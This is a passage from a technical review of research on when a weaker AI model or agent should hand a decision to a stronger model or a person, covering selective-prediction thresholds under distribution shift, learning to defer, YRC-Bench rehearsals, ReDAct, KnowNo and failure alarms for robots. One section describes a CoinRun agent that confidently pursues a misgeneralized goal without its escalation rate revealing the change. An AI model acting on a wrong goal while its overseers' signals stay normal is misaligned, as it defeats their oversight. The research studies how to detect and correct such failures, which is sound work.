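With this improvement, coverage on Qwen3-4B fell 7.4 points, from 60.1% to 52.7%. On Qwen3-0.6B, coverage fell only half a point at this target, but 10.4 points at a 20% target, where violations dropped from 12 to 4.

Saeed and colleagues noticed the rule while analysing their test results, and they say it needs confirmation on other shifts. Five of the original design's six violations on Qwen3-4B came from a single run, so much of the improvement there comes from correcting one lax threshold. The rule also can't help when the proxy tasks are easier than the target, because even the stricter threshold is then too permissive.

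In these experiments, the distance to known data, used alone as a score, separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Adding it to the learned score raised the number of violations over the three targets (5%, 10% and 20%) from 9 to 19 for the larger model and from 16 to 20 for the smaller one. Unfamiliar inputs were often difficult, but some were easy, and the MMLU questions were difficult without looking unfamiliar.

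Once a model is running, an alarm based on the unlabelled inputs can show that they have changed, but not how strict the new threshold should be. Saeed and colleagues had the model switch to the stricter threshold after an alarm. They compared this with using the learned score and its fixed threshold on simulated streams that changed from source questions to MMLU. The share of streams with a risk above 10% after the change fell from 98% to 44% on Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 100% to 84% on Qwen3-4B.

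### Bad ranking and a misplaced cut-off

If a score still ranks right answers above wrong ones in the target environment, but errors now begin at a higher score, raising the cut-off solves the problem. If many of the most confident answers are wrong, the ranking is bad and no cut-off will work.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a model's selective accuracy falls short of a perfect ranking. For a model with overall accuracy A, a perfect ranking accepts all the right answers before any wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then 100% up to a coverage of A, and A/c at any higher coverage c. One part of the shortfall is the ranking error,

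For a given share c of inputs, the gap is the mean chance of being right on the best possible selection minus the mean chance of being right on the inputs selected using the score.

Recalibrating the scores can't reduce this error if it keeps the inputs in the same order, because the top 20% or top 50% will still contain the same inputs. Only the cutoff score can change. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the error about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging changes the order.

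The violations in *SHIFT-JEV* came from both problems. The highest probability and the learned score ranked answers almost equally well within the shifted environments. With either one, a randomly chosen error had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen right answer about 75% of the time on Qwen3-0.6B and 80% on Qwen3-4B. Yet on Qwen3-0.6B, one had 15 violations and the other had 5. This difference must come mostly from where the shared cut-off fell in each environment.

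Saeed and colleagues also retrained the models on three of the target tasks and certified new thresholds with 160 labelled examples from each. An operator without target labels can't do this, but it helps show whether a failure comes from the model or the threshold. On the customer requests with a "none of the above" option, the retrained Qwen3-4B was right 96.3% of the time, so it could have answered every request and met the 10% risk target. But the threshold from the source and proxy data was so strict that the model declined them all. With a threshold from the target labels, the same model answered 68% of them with a risk of 3.4%.

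New labels did not help on the banking questions, where no threshold passed the test for either retrained model. The models were right 56% and 68% of the time, so with a perfect ranking they could have answered 62% and 76% of the questions within the 10% error target. The small sample made certification harder, but the ranking had also been very bad before the retraining. Among the 5% of decisions in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident, 30 to 60% were wrong on the banking questions and the financial tweets. Its overall accuracy on these sets was 19% and 38%, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 21% and 42% of them, but with its actual scores it could meet the target only by answering almost nothing.

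The failure was even clearer when Saeed and colleagues removed the right answer from the options, so that the model should have declined every question. With the certified learned score, Qwen3-0.6B declined 36% of these questions and Qwen3-4B only 17%.

Overconfidence can make the cut-off too low or spoil the ranking of answers, depending on the mix of inputs. If all the target questions are unfamiliar and the novice is about equally overconfident on all of them, their order hardly changes and a higher cut-off is enough. If familiar questions are mixed in, the unfamiliar ones move ahead of safer answers. This explains why the calibrator of Kamath and colleagues helped most on mixtures and hardly at all when every question came from the same dataset.

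### Scores that rank better

When the ranking is the problem, the developer needs a different score. Heng and Soh start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. It implies that the best possible score for an input x is the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the distribution of inputs that the novice gets right and p_w the distribution of those it gets wrong. If a(x) is the novice's chance of being right on x and A is its overall accuracy, Bayes' theorem gives

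p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [a(x) / (1 − a(x))] · [(1 − A) / A].

The frequency of x cancels out. Under covariate shift, a(x) stays the same, so the exact ratio would rank inputs correctly in both the source and the target.

In practice the developer has to estimate the ratio from source data. Heng and Soh do this by comparing an input's distance to training examples the novice got right with its distance to those the novice got wrong. Under the usual distance scores, by contrast, all unfamiliar inputs count as risky. Heng and Soh also combine their result with the raw margin, the difference between the network's two largest outputs before the softmax.

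They tested the scores on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, which include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. Each shifted test set also contained ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average ranking loss for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than random.

| Score | Ranking loss |
|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.474 |
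| Highest probability | 0.387 |
| Distance to right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.225 |
| Raw margin | 0.200 |
| Comparison of distances plus raw margin | 0.163 |

Most of the improvement over the highest probability came from the raw margin alone, which needs no extra data. On a shifted test set of Amazon product reviews, the best combination reduced the loss only from 0.401 to 0.387, and the raw margin did slightly worse than the highest probability. So a developer can't assume the best score for images is also best for text.

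The method needs labelled source examples, including some that the novice got wrong, and its estimates are least reliable for inputs unlike any of those examples. Heng and Soh also don't set a threshold, so a developer who adopts a better score still has to choose the threshold on source or proxy data.

### When the expert changes too

All of these experiments judge the threshold by the novice's errors alone. Under the cost rule, the novice should ask when its error rate is above c/L + b, so the best threshold changes with the expert's error rate b, even if the novice and its inputs stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If an expert's error rate rises by 11 points,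 the error rate at which the novice should ask also rises by 11 points, for example from 11% to 22%.

Mou and colleagues trained two systems to decide when to hand a case to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. One learns a separate rule for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and takes into account whether the expert was right on the cases handed over earlier. They compared both with a standard system that ignores time.

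On small colour images, the simulated experts followed the accuracy of three real annotators over 50 steps. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the standard system got 90.4% of images right and the recurrent one 93.7%. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The new systems asked more often while the expert was accurate and classified more images themselves when the expert became less accurate. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was within the margin of error.

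They also found improvements on chest X-rays and hate speech, but with simulated experts. For the X-rays, they took the fatigue pattern from a study of radiologists and exaggerated it to make the differences between methods easier to see.

When the expert behaved as in training, removing all feedback on whether the expert had been right lowered the recurrent system's accuracy on the images by at most 0.36 points, because the position in the sequence already provided most of the information the system needed. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. An operator could therefore adjust for a known daily pattern of fatigue without labels from the target, but would need earlier records of the expert's answers and outcomes.

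Mou and colleagues kept the task fixed. In a new environment, the expert may also find the cases harder, and past records would not show how much harder. Any available feedback covers only the cases that the novice escalates. If the novice stops asking because the expert was tired, it cannot tell when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest that it occasionally ask to check.

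## Experiments that rehearse the new environment with a weakened agent

For an agent that acts over many steps, a developer can go beyond stand-in data and rehearse the whole situation, with one agent as the novice, another as the expert, and familiar tasks in place of the new ones. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) proposed such a rehearsal in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* and tested it on grid puzzles, video games and a simulated robot arm.

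### The YRC-0 setting

In the Yield and Request Control (YRC) problem, a coordination policy decides at every step whether the novice or the expert chooses the next action. An escalation threshold is a simple coordination policy that returns control to the novice as soon as its confidence recovers.

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, studies this problem in the YRC-0 setting, where the developer has only the novice and the source tasks until deployment. The coordination policy has access to the novice's observations and internal calculations, but not the expert's.

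The preprint covers 19 environments in three groups:

- three MiniGrid puzzles, where the agent crosses a small grid and the target grids are larger (8×8 instead of 5×5 in a puzzle with a key and a locked door);
- 11 Procgen video games, with easy levels as the source and hard levels as the target;
- five CLIPort tasks, where a robot arm moves objects as instructed and the target has new shapes and colours.

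For the puzzles and games, the expert is an agent that Danesh and colleagues trained on the target tasks. For the robot arm, it is a hand-written program. None of the experts is a person, so the experiments leave out human problems such as fatigue.

### What asking costs

The reward at step t is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄ · x_t.

Here R(s_t, a_t) is the task reward for the action, and x_t is 1 if the expert acts and 0 if the novice does. R̄ is the expert's average reward per step in the target environment, and α sets the penalty for each step of help as a fraction of R̄. At α = 1, an agent that asks for help at every step gets a total reward of about zero, because the penalties cancel the reward the expert collects.

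Help is a greater burden for some users than for others, so Danesh and colleagues evaluate each method at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1. They score the method by the area under its curve of mean return against α. Suppose an expert earns 8 points in a 100-step episode, so R̄ is 0.08, and a novice earns 4 points alone. At one threshold, the novice asks for help on 30 steps and the pair earns 7 points.

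| Policy | Points before the cost of help | After cost, α = 1/6 | After cost, α = 1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 8 | 6.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Threshold | 7 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Never ask | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Always asking is narrowly best when the penalty for asking is smallest, but the threshold policy has the largest area under its curve. If a policy stays the same for every α, its curve is a straight line, so the area depends only on the return at the middle of the range. A developer who knows the penalty for asking should compare policies at that penalty instead.

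### How the rehearsal works

The procedure for choosing a threshold is as follows:

1. Train the novice on the source tasks until it does them well.
2. Train a second agent in the same way, but with much less practice. This weakened copy plays the novice.
3. Let the fully trained novice play the expert. It has mastered the source tasks, just as the real expert has mastered the target tasks.
4. Run the weakened copy alone on the source tasks for 64 episodes and record its confidence at each step.
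5. Take the lowest score, the 10th percentile, the 20th percentile and so on up to the highest score. These are the 11 candidate thresholds.
6. Run the weakened copy and its stand-in expert together on source tasks with each candidate.
7. Keep the threshold with the highest mean reward after the cost of help, and use it for the real novice and the real expert in the target.

Danesh and colleagues call this way of predicting performance a simulated validator. Unlike most validators for classifiers, it can compare thresholds for a single novice, because it measures the reward that two agents earn together. It also needs no target inputs.

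### Matching the rehearsal to the target

The weakened copy should need about as much help as the real novice will. Ideally, its mean return on the source tasks would equal the real novice's mean return on the target tasks. To save computation, Danesh and colleagues settled for two looser conditions:

- the weakened copy earns at most five times what the real novice earns in the target;
- the weakened copy earns at most half of what the real novice earns in the source.

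These conditions allow poor matches. Suppose the novice earns 9 points per episode in the source and 3 in the target. The ideal weakened copy would also earn 3, but any copy that earns 4.5 or less passes, even one that earns almost nothing. If the novice still earns 8 in the target, the limit is still 4.5, so the rehearsal exaggerates how much help the novice needs. The first condition makes a difference only if the novice loses more than 90% of its return in the new environment.

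The appendix to the preprint gives one recipe for weakening the agents in each group, instead of adjusting the amount of practice to each environment. Danesh and colleagues halved the training for the puzzles and games, and for the robot arm they used a copy trained on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. (The main text describes the weakened copy differently, as an agent trained on fewer tasks.)

Episodes can also differ in length between the rehearsal and the target. DuoAI's *Train a Coordination Policy*, a tutorial for software that grew out of the benchmark, sets the same penalty per request in both. Suppose this penalty is 0.02 points, and an expert earns 8 points in either environment but needs 80 steps in the source and 200 in the target. An agent that asks at every step would lose 1.6 points in the rehearsal and 4 in the target, so the rehearsal understates the total penalty for frequent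 requests.

Checking the first condition requires the novice's mean return on the target tasks. That return is feedback from the target, so the full procedure doesn't quite fit YRC-0. Danesh and colleagues call this requirement a minimal and reasonable assumption, because nobody could predict performance in the target without knowing something about how it differs from the source.

Measuring the novice's success rate takes less feedback than testing thresholds directly. If every episode ends in success or failure, 100 runs of the novice alone give its success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Dividing the same 100 runs among ten thresholds would give each a standard error of up to 16 points, and the expert would have to be present. However, running a robot alone 100 times in a new hospital may be too dangerous, and that danger is why its developer wanted a threshold.

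A developer could run the rehearsal without knowing the novice's target return, but wouldn't know whether to trust the result. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments that failed the two conditions, and they report in a footnote that the simulated validator did badly in many of them. Procgen has 16 games and the benchmark uses 11, so they may have excluded up to five from Procgen alone. Without feedback from the target environment, a developer can't tell whether it is more like the 19 environments Danesh and colleagues kept or the ones they excluded.

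### Results in the 19 environments

Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies with 23 methods. The methods they describe add up to 23 if each combination of inputs counts separately:

- three fixed rules, which are to always ask, to never ask, and to toss a fair coin at every step;
- asking at random with a probability chosen in the rehearsal;
- thresholds on five confidence scores, which are the highest probability, the margin, the entropy, the largest raw output (or logit) and the energy, a score based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits;
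- thresholds on an anomaly score called Deep SVDD, with seven combinations of inputs;
- an oracle with the same seven combinations of inputs, which learns when to ask by practising in the target with the real expert.

The oracle isn't allowed in YRC-0 and serves only to show what is possible. That leaves a developer 16 methods to choose from, 13 of which use the rehearsal.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. A method that used the rehearsal was best in 14 environments, and one of the fixed rules was best in the other five. Danesh and colleagues take this as evidence that the rehearsal is effective, but it is weak evidence because 13 of the 16 methods used the rehearsal. If all 16 were equally good and luck decided the winner, those 13 would be expected to win in about 15 environments.

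Asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. This result depends partly on the reward in the preprint, which has no penalty for switching control, although Duo-ai includes an optional one. If an agent asks at random on 20% of steps, control switches about 32 times in a 100-step episode, compared with at most twice if it asks on 20 consecutive steps. Random requests would probably do much worse with a human operator, who needs time to understand the situation.

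Confidence thresholds did very well in a few environments. In the key-and-door puzzle, a threshold on the largest logit matched the oracle, and in Climber, a platform-climbing game, confidence thresholds were statistically indistinguishable from it. They did worst on the robot arm. In packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best threshold scored 0.73 and the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83. On the other four robot tasks, even the weakest oracle scored at least 21 to 40% higher than any method allowed in YRC-0.

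Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. The appendix describes the Deep SVDD rule backwards, with the expert taking over when the anomaly score is low. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the code worked that way too, the comparison would be unfair to Deep SVDD.

### Whether validation is the bottleneck

Danesh and colleagues split each method into a proposer, which produces candidate policies such as the 11 thresholds, and a validator, which chooses among them. They then replaced one part at a time with an oracle to find out which part limited the method's performance.

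The oracle validator tests each candidate in the target with the real novice and expert. It improved results very little in most environments, except mainly in the video games Bossfight and CoinRun. The oracle proposer supplies policies that a neural network learned in the target, and the simulated validator still chooses among them. This improved results greatly in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the main problem with the methods is that they consider too few kinds of policy, and that the simulated validator is generally reliable.

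The first half of this conclusion is well supported for the environments tested. If even the best of the 11 thresholds performs far below the oracle, choosing better among them can't close the gap. On the robot arm, a developer would need a different kind of rule, or at least a different score.

The second half is much less certain. The exclusions removed environments where the rehearsal was a poor match, and the validator did badly in many of those. The experiment therefore measures how well the validator works when the rehearsal roughly resembles the target, but not how often the rehearsal will resemble it.

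A small loss from validation can also mean that the choice of threshold hardly mattered. Suppose the agent scores between 5.0 and 5.4 points in the target with each of the 11 thresholds, and the oracle scores 8. The worst threshold is only 0.4 points below the best, so a validator that picked at random would also look reliable. Random asking did well, which suggests that some of the confidence scores carried little information about when the agent needed help. With such scores, the threshold mostly sets how often the agent asks.

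The proposer and the validator also depend on each other. The oracle proposer was trained with the real expert in the target environment, so most of its candidates were probably good before the validator scored them. A developer in YRC-0 would have to find complex policies using only the rehearsal. Some of these would do well by exploiting behaviours of the weakened copy that the real novice doesn't share, and the simulated validator would give them high scores. The validator's reliability with 11 thresholds is therefore weak evidence that it would be reliable with thousands of neural networks trained in the rehearsal.

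### A threshold from another agent's scores

The developer uses the rehearsal to choose a threshold for the weakened copy, but needs one for the real novice, whose confidence scores may be on a different scale. DuoAI's *Source code for duo_ai.algorithms.logit* collects scores from the weakened copy, takes percentiles of them as candidate thresholds, and applies the same numerical values in the rehearsal and in the target environment. The preprint describes the same way of generating candidates.

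An agent usually becomes more decisive with training, so the same threshold can make the weakened copy and the real novice ask for help at different rates. Suppose the best threshold in the rehearsal is a probability of 0.50, which is the 30th percentile of the weakened copy's scores, so the copy asks on roughly 30% of steps. The real novice has trained for twice as long, and even in the target environment only 4% of its scores are below 0.50. It will therefore ask on about 4% of steps, although it may need help just as often as the copy.

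Another problem with the largest logit and the energy is that they can change when the agent's behaviour doesn't. Adding 5 to every logit raises both scores by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. Two separately trained networks can therefore act alike and have very different scores. These differences aren't always harmful, since a threshold on the largest logit matched the oracle in the key-and-door puzzle.

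The oracle validator can't fully reveal this problem, because it chooses from the same 11 numbers. If nearly all the real novice's scores are above 0.95 but only one or two candidates are, the oracle validator has few useful candidates to choose from. The resulting loss would look like the proposer's fault, but it would occur because the candidates came from the wrong agent.

One remedy is to carry over the threshold's percentile instead of its value. In the example, the developer would take the 30th percentile of the real novice's scores on the source tasks, which might be 0.80. A developer who has unlabelled observations from the target could take the percentile from the novice's scores there, which would set the escalation rate directly. Both options assume that the real novice should ask about as often as the weakened copy did. Danesh and colleagues did not compare them.

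### An agent that asked too late

A weakened copy may also fail for different reasons than the real novice. The copy makes mistakes because it has had too little practice, and it is probably unsure when it makes them. A fully trained agent in a new environment can be confident and wrong, as in an earlier experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

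They studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. Their novice played CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the novice learned to run right. In the target environment, the coin could be anywhere, and the novice often jumped over it and carried on to the wall at the end. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and every other outcome earned nothing.

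Trinh and colleagues trained an expert in the target environment and ran it with the novice on 1,000 levels. They tested five rules for when the novice should ask for help, based on its highest action probability, its largest logit, the probability of its chosen action, the logit of that action, and the entropy. Each threshold was a percentile of the novice's own scores in the source environment, which avoided a mismatch in scale between two agents' scores. They did not penalize asking for help, and compared the rules at equal rates of asking.

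Escalation rates were almost the same in the target as in the source. A threshold at the 20th percentile of the source scores led to requests on about 20% of steps in the target, and thresholds at other percentiles carried over similarly. An operator who monitored only the rate would not have noticed that the novice was now pursuing the wrong goal.

Under all five rules, the agent reached the coin more often than the novice did alone, with no significant difference between the rules. But the novice rarely asked for help when it came to the coin. Most of its requests came at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Help at that point was presumably still useful because the expert could sometimes go back, but it would have come too late in a task with irreversible mistakes.

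Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into a small ball and treats distance from the centre as a sign of something new. With the screen image as input, it did only slightly better than the confidence rules, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better with the novice's internal features. Even then, the requests were spread over the whole level and had no apparent link to the coin.

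Asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests also come early in the level. For example, suppose the pair gets the coin if the expert acts on at least one of the five steps before the novice would jump over the coin. Asking at random on 20% of steps gives a 67% chance of this (1 − 0.8⁵). A rule that asks equally often but only at the wall has no chance. Late requests by other rules could also partly explain why random asking did well in some of the YRC-Bench environments.

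Trinh and colleagues trained two rules in the target environment itself to see how much better a rule could be. Both did far better than all the other rules, and better than the expert playing alone. Asking at every step was therefore not the best policy, even when help was free, because the novice was sometimes the better player.

The first of these rules used the screen image. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second used only the novice's internal features, and asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It tended to ask near ledges, where many coins were and the novice was prone to jump over them.

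Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's features don't represent the coin at all. This would explain why its confidence didn't fall when the coin was in an unusual place, but the evidence is indirect. Training a small classifier to detect the coin from the features would test the conclusion more directly. The second rule did very well without appearing to recognize the coin, so the features did contain useful information about when to ask. Finding that information required practice in the target environment, which a developer in YRC-0 doesn't have.

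The later benchmark's results are consistent with the idea that a novice's features leave out information that matters for deciding when to ask for help. In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did better when its inputs included the raw observation than when it had only the novice's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the observations are simple and the novice's features already capture most of the relevant information.

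YRC-Bench also includes CoinRun, but its target has harder levels instead of moved coins, so it doesn't test whether a rehearsal would help with goal misgeneralization. A rehearsal probably wouldn't help, because it would use the original levels, where the coin is always at the far right. The weakened copy would need help with difficult jumps, and its stand-in expert, the fully trained novice, would help by running to the right. The rehearsal might find a good threshold for asking about jumps, but the developer wouldn't learn what happens when the coin is somewhere else.

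## Experiments with language-model agents and robots

A developer who can't build a convincing rehearsal can set the threshold by budget instead. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of language models. A small, cheap model chooses each action, and a larger, more expensive one takes over a step whenever the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold. The developer decides how many calls to the larger model an average episode may use and sets the threshold accordingly.

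### Matching a budget

The calibration has three steps:

1. Run the small model alone for 100 episodes and record its uncertainty at every step.
2. Treat each recorded value as a candidate threshold and count how many steps per episode lie above it.
3. Keep the candidate whose average count is closest to the budget, which was five calls per episode.

Setting the threshold for asking for help needs neither right answers nor the larger model. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the small model Qwen3-80B took 2,411 steps in 100 episodes, so a budget of five calls per episode puts the threshold near the 79th percentile of its scores. The most successful score was perplexity, here the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the chosen action.

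The table compares this threshold with random requests at the same intended rate. The second benchmark, MiniGrid, is the puzzle with a key and a locked door.

| Policy | ALFWorld: success | Calls per episode | MiniGrid: success | Calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | 85.5% | 0 |
| Random requests to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 3.7 | 93.0% | 4.5 |
| Perplexity threshold | 80.8% | 3.6 | 95.0% | 3.5 |
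| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 24.7 | 99.0% | 19.1 |

On ALFWorld, the threshold matched GPT-5.2 at about a third of the price ($16 for 400 episodes, compared with $45). It gained 12.5 points, but requesting help at random gained 8.7. The 3.8-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, though perplexity also beat random requests in the other pairings of models. With Llama 3.3 70B as the small model, the threshold had an advantage in that comparison because it made about 30% more calls than the random policy.

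Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that the calibration is flawed because a call to the larger model changes the small model's later scores. Suppose the small model gets lost and is uncertain for ten steps in a row. Calibration counts this as ten calls, but in use the larger model may get it back on track at the first call, so the other nine never happen.

Piatrashyn and colleagues describe the resulting discrepancy as slight, but on ALFWorld the uncertainty thresholds led to only 2.9 to 3.7 calls per episode, against a budget of five. The random policy ignores the uncertainty scores but fell short by a similar amount, so part of the shortfall must come from shorter episodes, perhaps because help let more of them succeed before the 50-step limit. They suggest a warm-up run with the larger model switched on, during which the developer keeps adjusting the threshold until the number of calls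 matches the budget. This only requires counting calls, so an operator could do it in a new environment without labels.

The method controls the number of calls for help but doesn't limit the risk of mistakes. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, marked 856 of the small model's 2,411 calibration steps as mistakes, or 8.6 per episode. Five calls per episode can't cover that many, although an early call may prevent later mistakes. Perplexity also ranks steps only moderately well, since a mistaken step had a higher score than a sound one 68% of the time. If a new environment doubled the number of mistakes, the calibration would still aim for five calls.

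Both benchmarks used the same kind of task for calibration and testing, so neither measures what happens after a shift. In a side experiment on MiniGrid, the success rate of the novice, Qwen3-80B, fell from 85.5% to 63.0% when the models could see only part of the grid, while that of the larger expert, Qwen3-235B, fell from 92.5% to 20.1%. This suggests that an operator who kept the same pair and help budget after a shift could be getting help from an expert much worse than the novice.

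### Agents that decide in words

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models that decide in words whether to escalate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's, but in the Qwen3.5 family the larger model had the higher threshold (81% compared with 56%).

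The four tasks were based on records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The language model first made a prediction and then, in a second message, chose whether to act on it or escalate. Each prompt included a hint from a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases using yes-or-no questions. One hint was that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan.

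DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to estimate the accuracy it implied. The implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 cases, though the measure is rough because escalation rates didn't always fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A developer who corrected the model's escalation threshold using loans would therefore make its escalation decisions worse on toxic comments.

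Instructions helped some models decide when to escalate. If an error carries four times the penalty of an escalation, a model should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases by default, in 63.9% when the prompt stated the penalties, and in 61.9% when it could reason at length first. With both changes, it reached 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

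Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations for hotels, loans and comments, treating an error as 2 to 50 times as bad as an escalation. The model then made the right choice every time on the film task, which they had left out of training.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. The film prompts still contained hints about how accurate a prediction would be, which came from a decision tree trained on labels from the new domain. The model only had to subtract the given percentage from 100%, multiply by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. It had learned a calculation that works in any domain, but not how to tell when its own predictions are unreliable.

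A test without hints supports this reading. On hotels and loans, both of which were in the training data, the share of right choices fell from 100% to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. The 84% overstates how well the model judged individual cases, because a model that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would also often be right. It would always act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and always escalate at 8 and above. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends most on the case, the fine-tuned model was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

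### A threshold in closed form

Shaikh's threshold of q − c/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, applies to the last step of an answer. For a handover partway through, the formula also needs κ, the cost of each further step by the weaker model, and T, the total number of steps. At step t, the weaker model should hand over if its estimated chance of eventual success is below

q − c/L + (T − t)κ/L.

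The last term raises the threshold early, when handing over saves the most steps. Shaikh's simulation uses q = 0.90, c = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and T = 40, so the threshold falls from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last.

The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. In the simulation, the weaker model starts with a 60% chance of success, so under this formula it handed over 62% of questions at the first step. A rule that also accounts for the value of waiting kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step. This rule was more accurate (96.0% versus 93.4%) and used less computation.

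An operator knows the costs in a new environment and can estimate T from unlabelled runs, but the other two inputs, q and the estimated chance of success, need labels. If q falls from 0.90 to 0.70 in the new environment, the final threshold should fall from 0.75 to 0.55, and a weaker model with a 65% chance of success should stop asking for help. Shaikh estimates the chance of success with a model fitted to labelled runs. He proves that errors in this estimate add at most L times their average size to the expected cost of a decision at the threshold above, but measuring their size also requires labels.

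The simulation also shows how a shift could distort the estimate. Shaikh gave some failing answers the same signals as successful ones. As these answers rose from zero to 30% of all failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the agent asked for help less often, with its escalation rate falling from 47% to 37%.

Shaikh also ran a simpler version, with one constant threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The weaker model solved 62.3% alone and the stronger one 80.9%. Handing 37% of the tasks to the stronger model raised accuracy to 74.7% without generating more text overall, because the weaker model abandoned many failing answers early. The stronger model solved only 55.7% of the tasks that the weaker one failed, so its overall accuracy overstates how much it helps on hard cases. The success estimates came from labelled tasks in the same benchmark, and the test involved no shift.

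### Robots that ask when several plans seem possible

KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applies conformal prediction to robots that take spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option above a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.65 and the metal bowl 0.30. With a cutoff of 0.20, both options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

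The cutoff is calibrated on 400 scenarios with known right answers. If the person always answers correctly, a plan can fail only when the set doesn't include the right option, so the conformal guarantee on the set also applies to the whole task. With 99% confidence over the sampling of calibration scenarios, the robot completes at least the chosen share of new tasks from the same distribution.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. This keeps the guarantee valid even though an agent's actions change what it sees next. As long as each set of options contains the correct one, the robot and the person together follow the correct path, as in the calibration data. Once a set misses it, the task already counts as a failure under the guarantee, so what the robot sees afterwards doesn't affect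 the result.

A robot arm sorting toy food had a target success rate of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials and finished the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry out its plans.

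The guarantee also covers tasks with and without help together. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from the 33% of trials without help, the error rate in those trials (the selective risk) would be 39%.

In these experiments, the test scenarios came from the same distributions as the calibration scenarios. How often the robot needed help varied widely between distributions. In a simulated task with a target of 85%, it asked for help 18% of the time when an instruction used unusual names for objects, 69% when it left a direction vague, and 79% when it left a number vague. Ren and colleagues calibrated separately for each kind of instruction, so the results don't show how well a cutoff set for the first would work for the others. For a robot in a new home, they envisage recalibrating with right answers supplied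 by the resident. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took them an hour and a half.

### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

Some robot developers have records of successful runs but few of failures. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build a failure alarm using only records of successful runs. A robot could use such an alarm to call an operator.

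One method trains a network to give high scores to camera images and robot positions unlike those in successful demonstrations, then records its scores on new successful runs. It uses some of these runs to find the average score at each moment. It then measures how far the remaining runs rise above that average and sets an upper limit that 95% of them never cross. The limit varies over time because some parts of a task, such as gripping an object, look less regular than others.

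A new successful run under the same conditions has at most about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm at any point. The method doesn't guarantee how many failures it will catch, because the calibration data included no failures.

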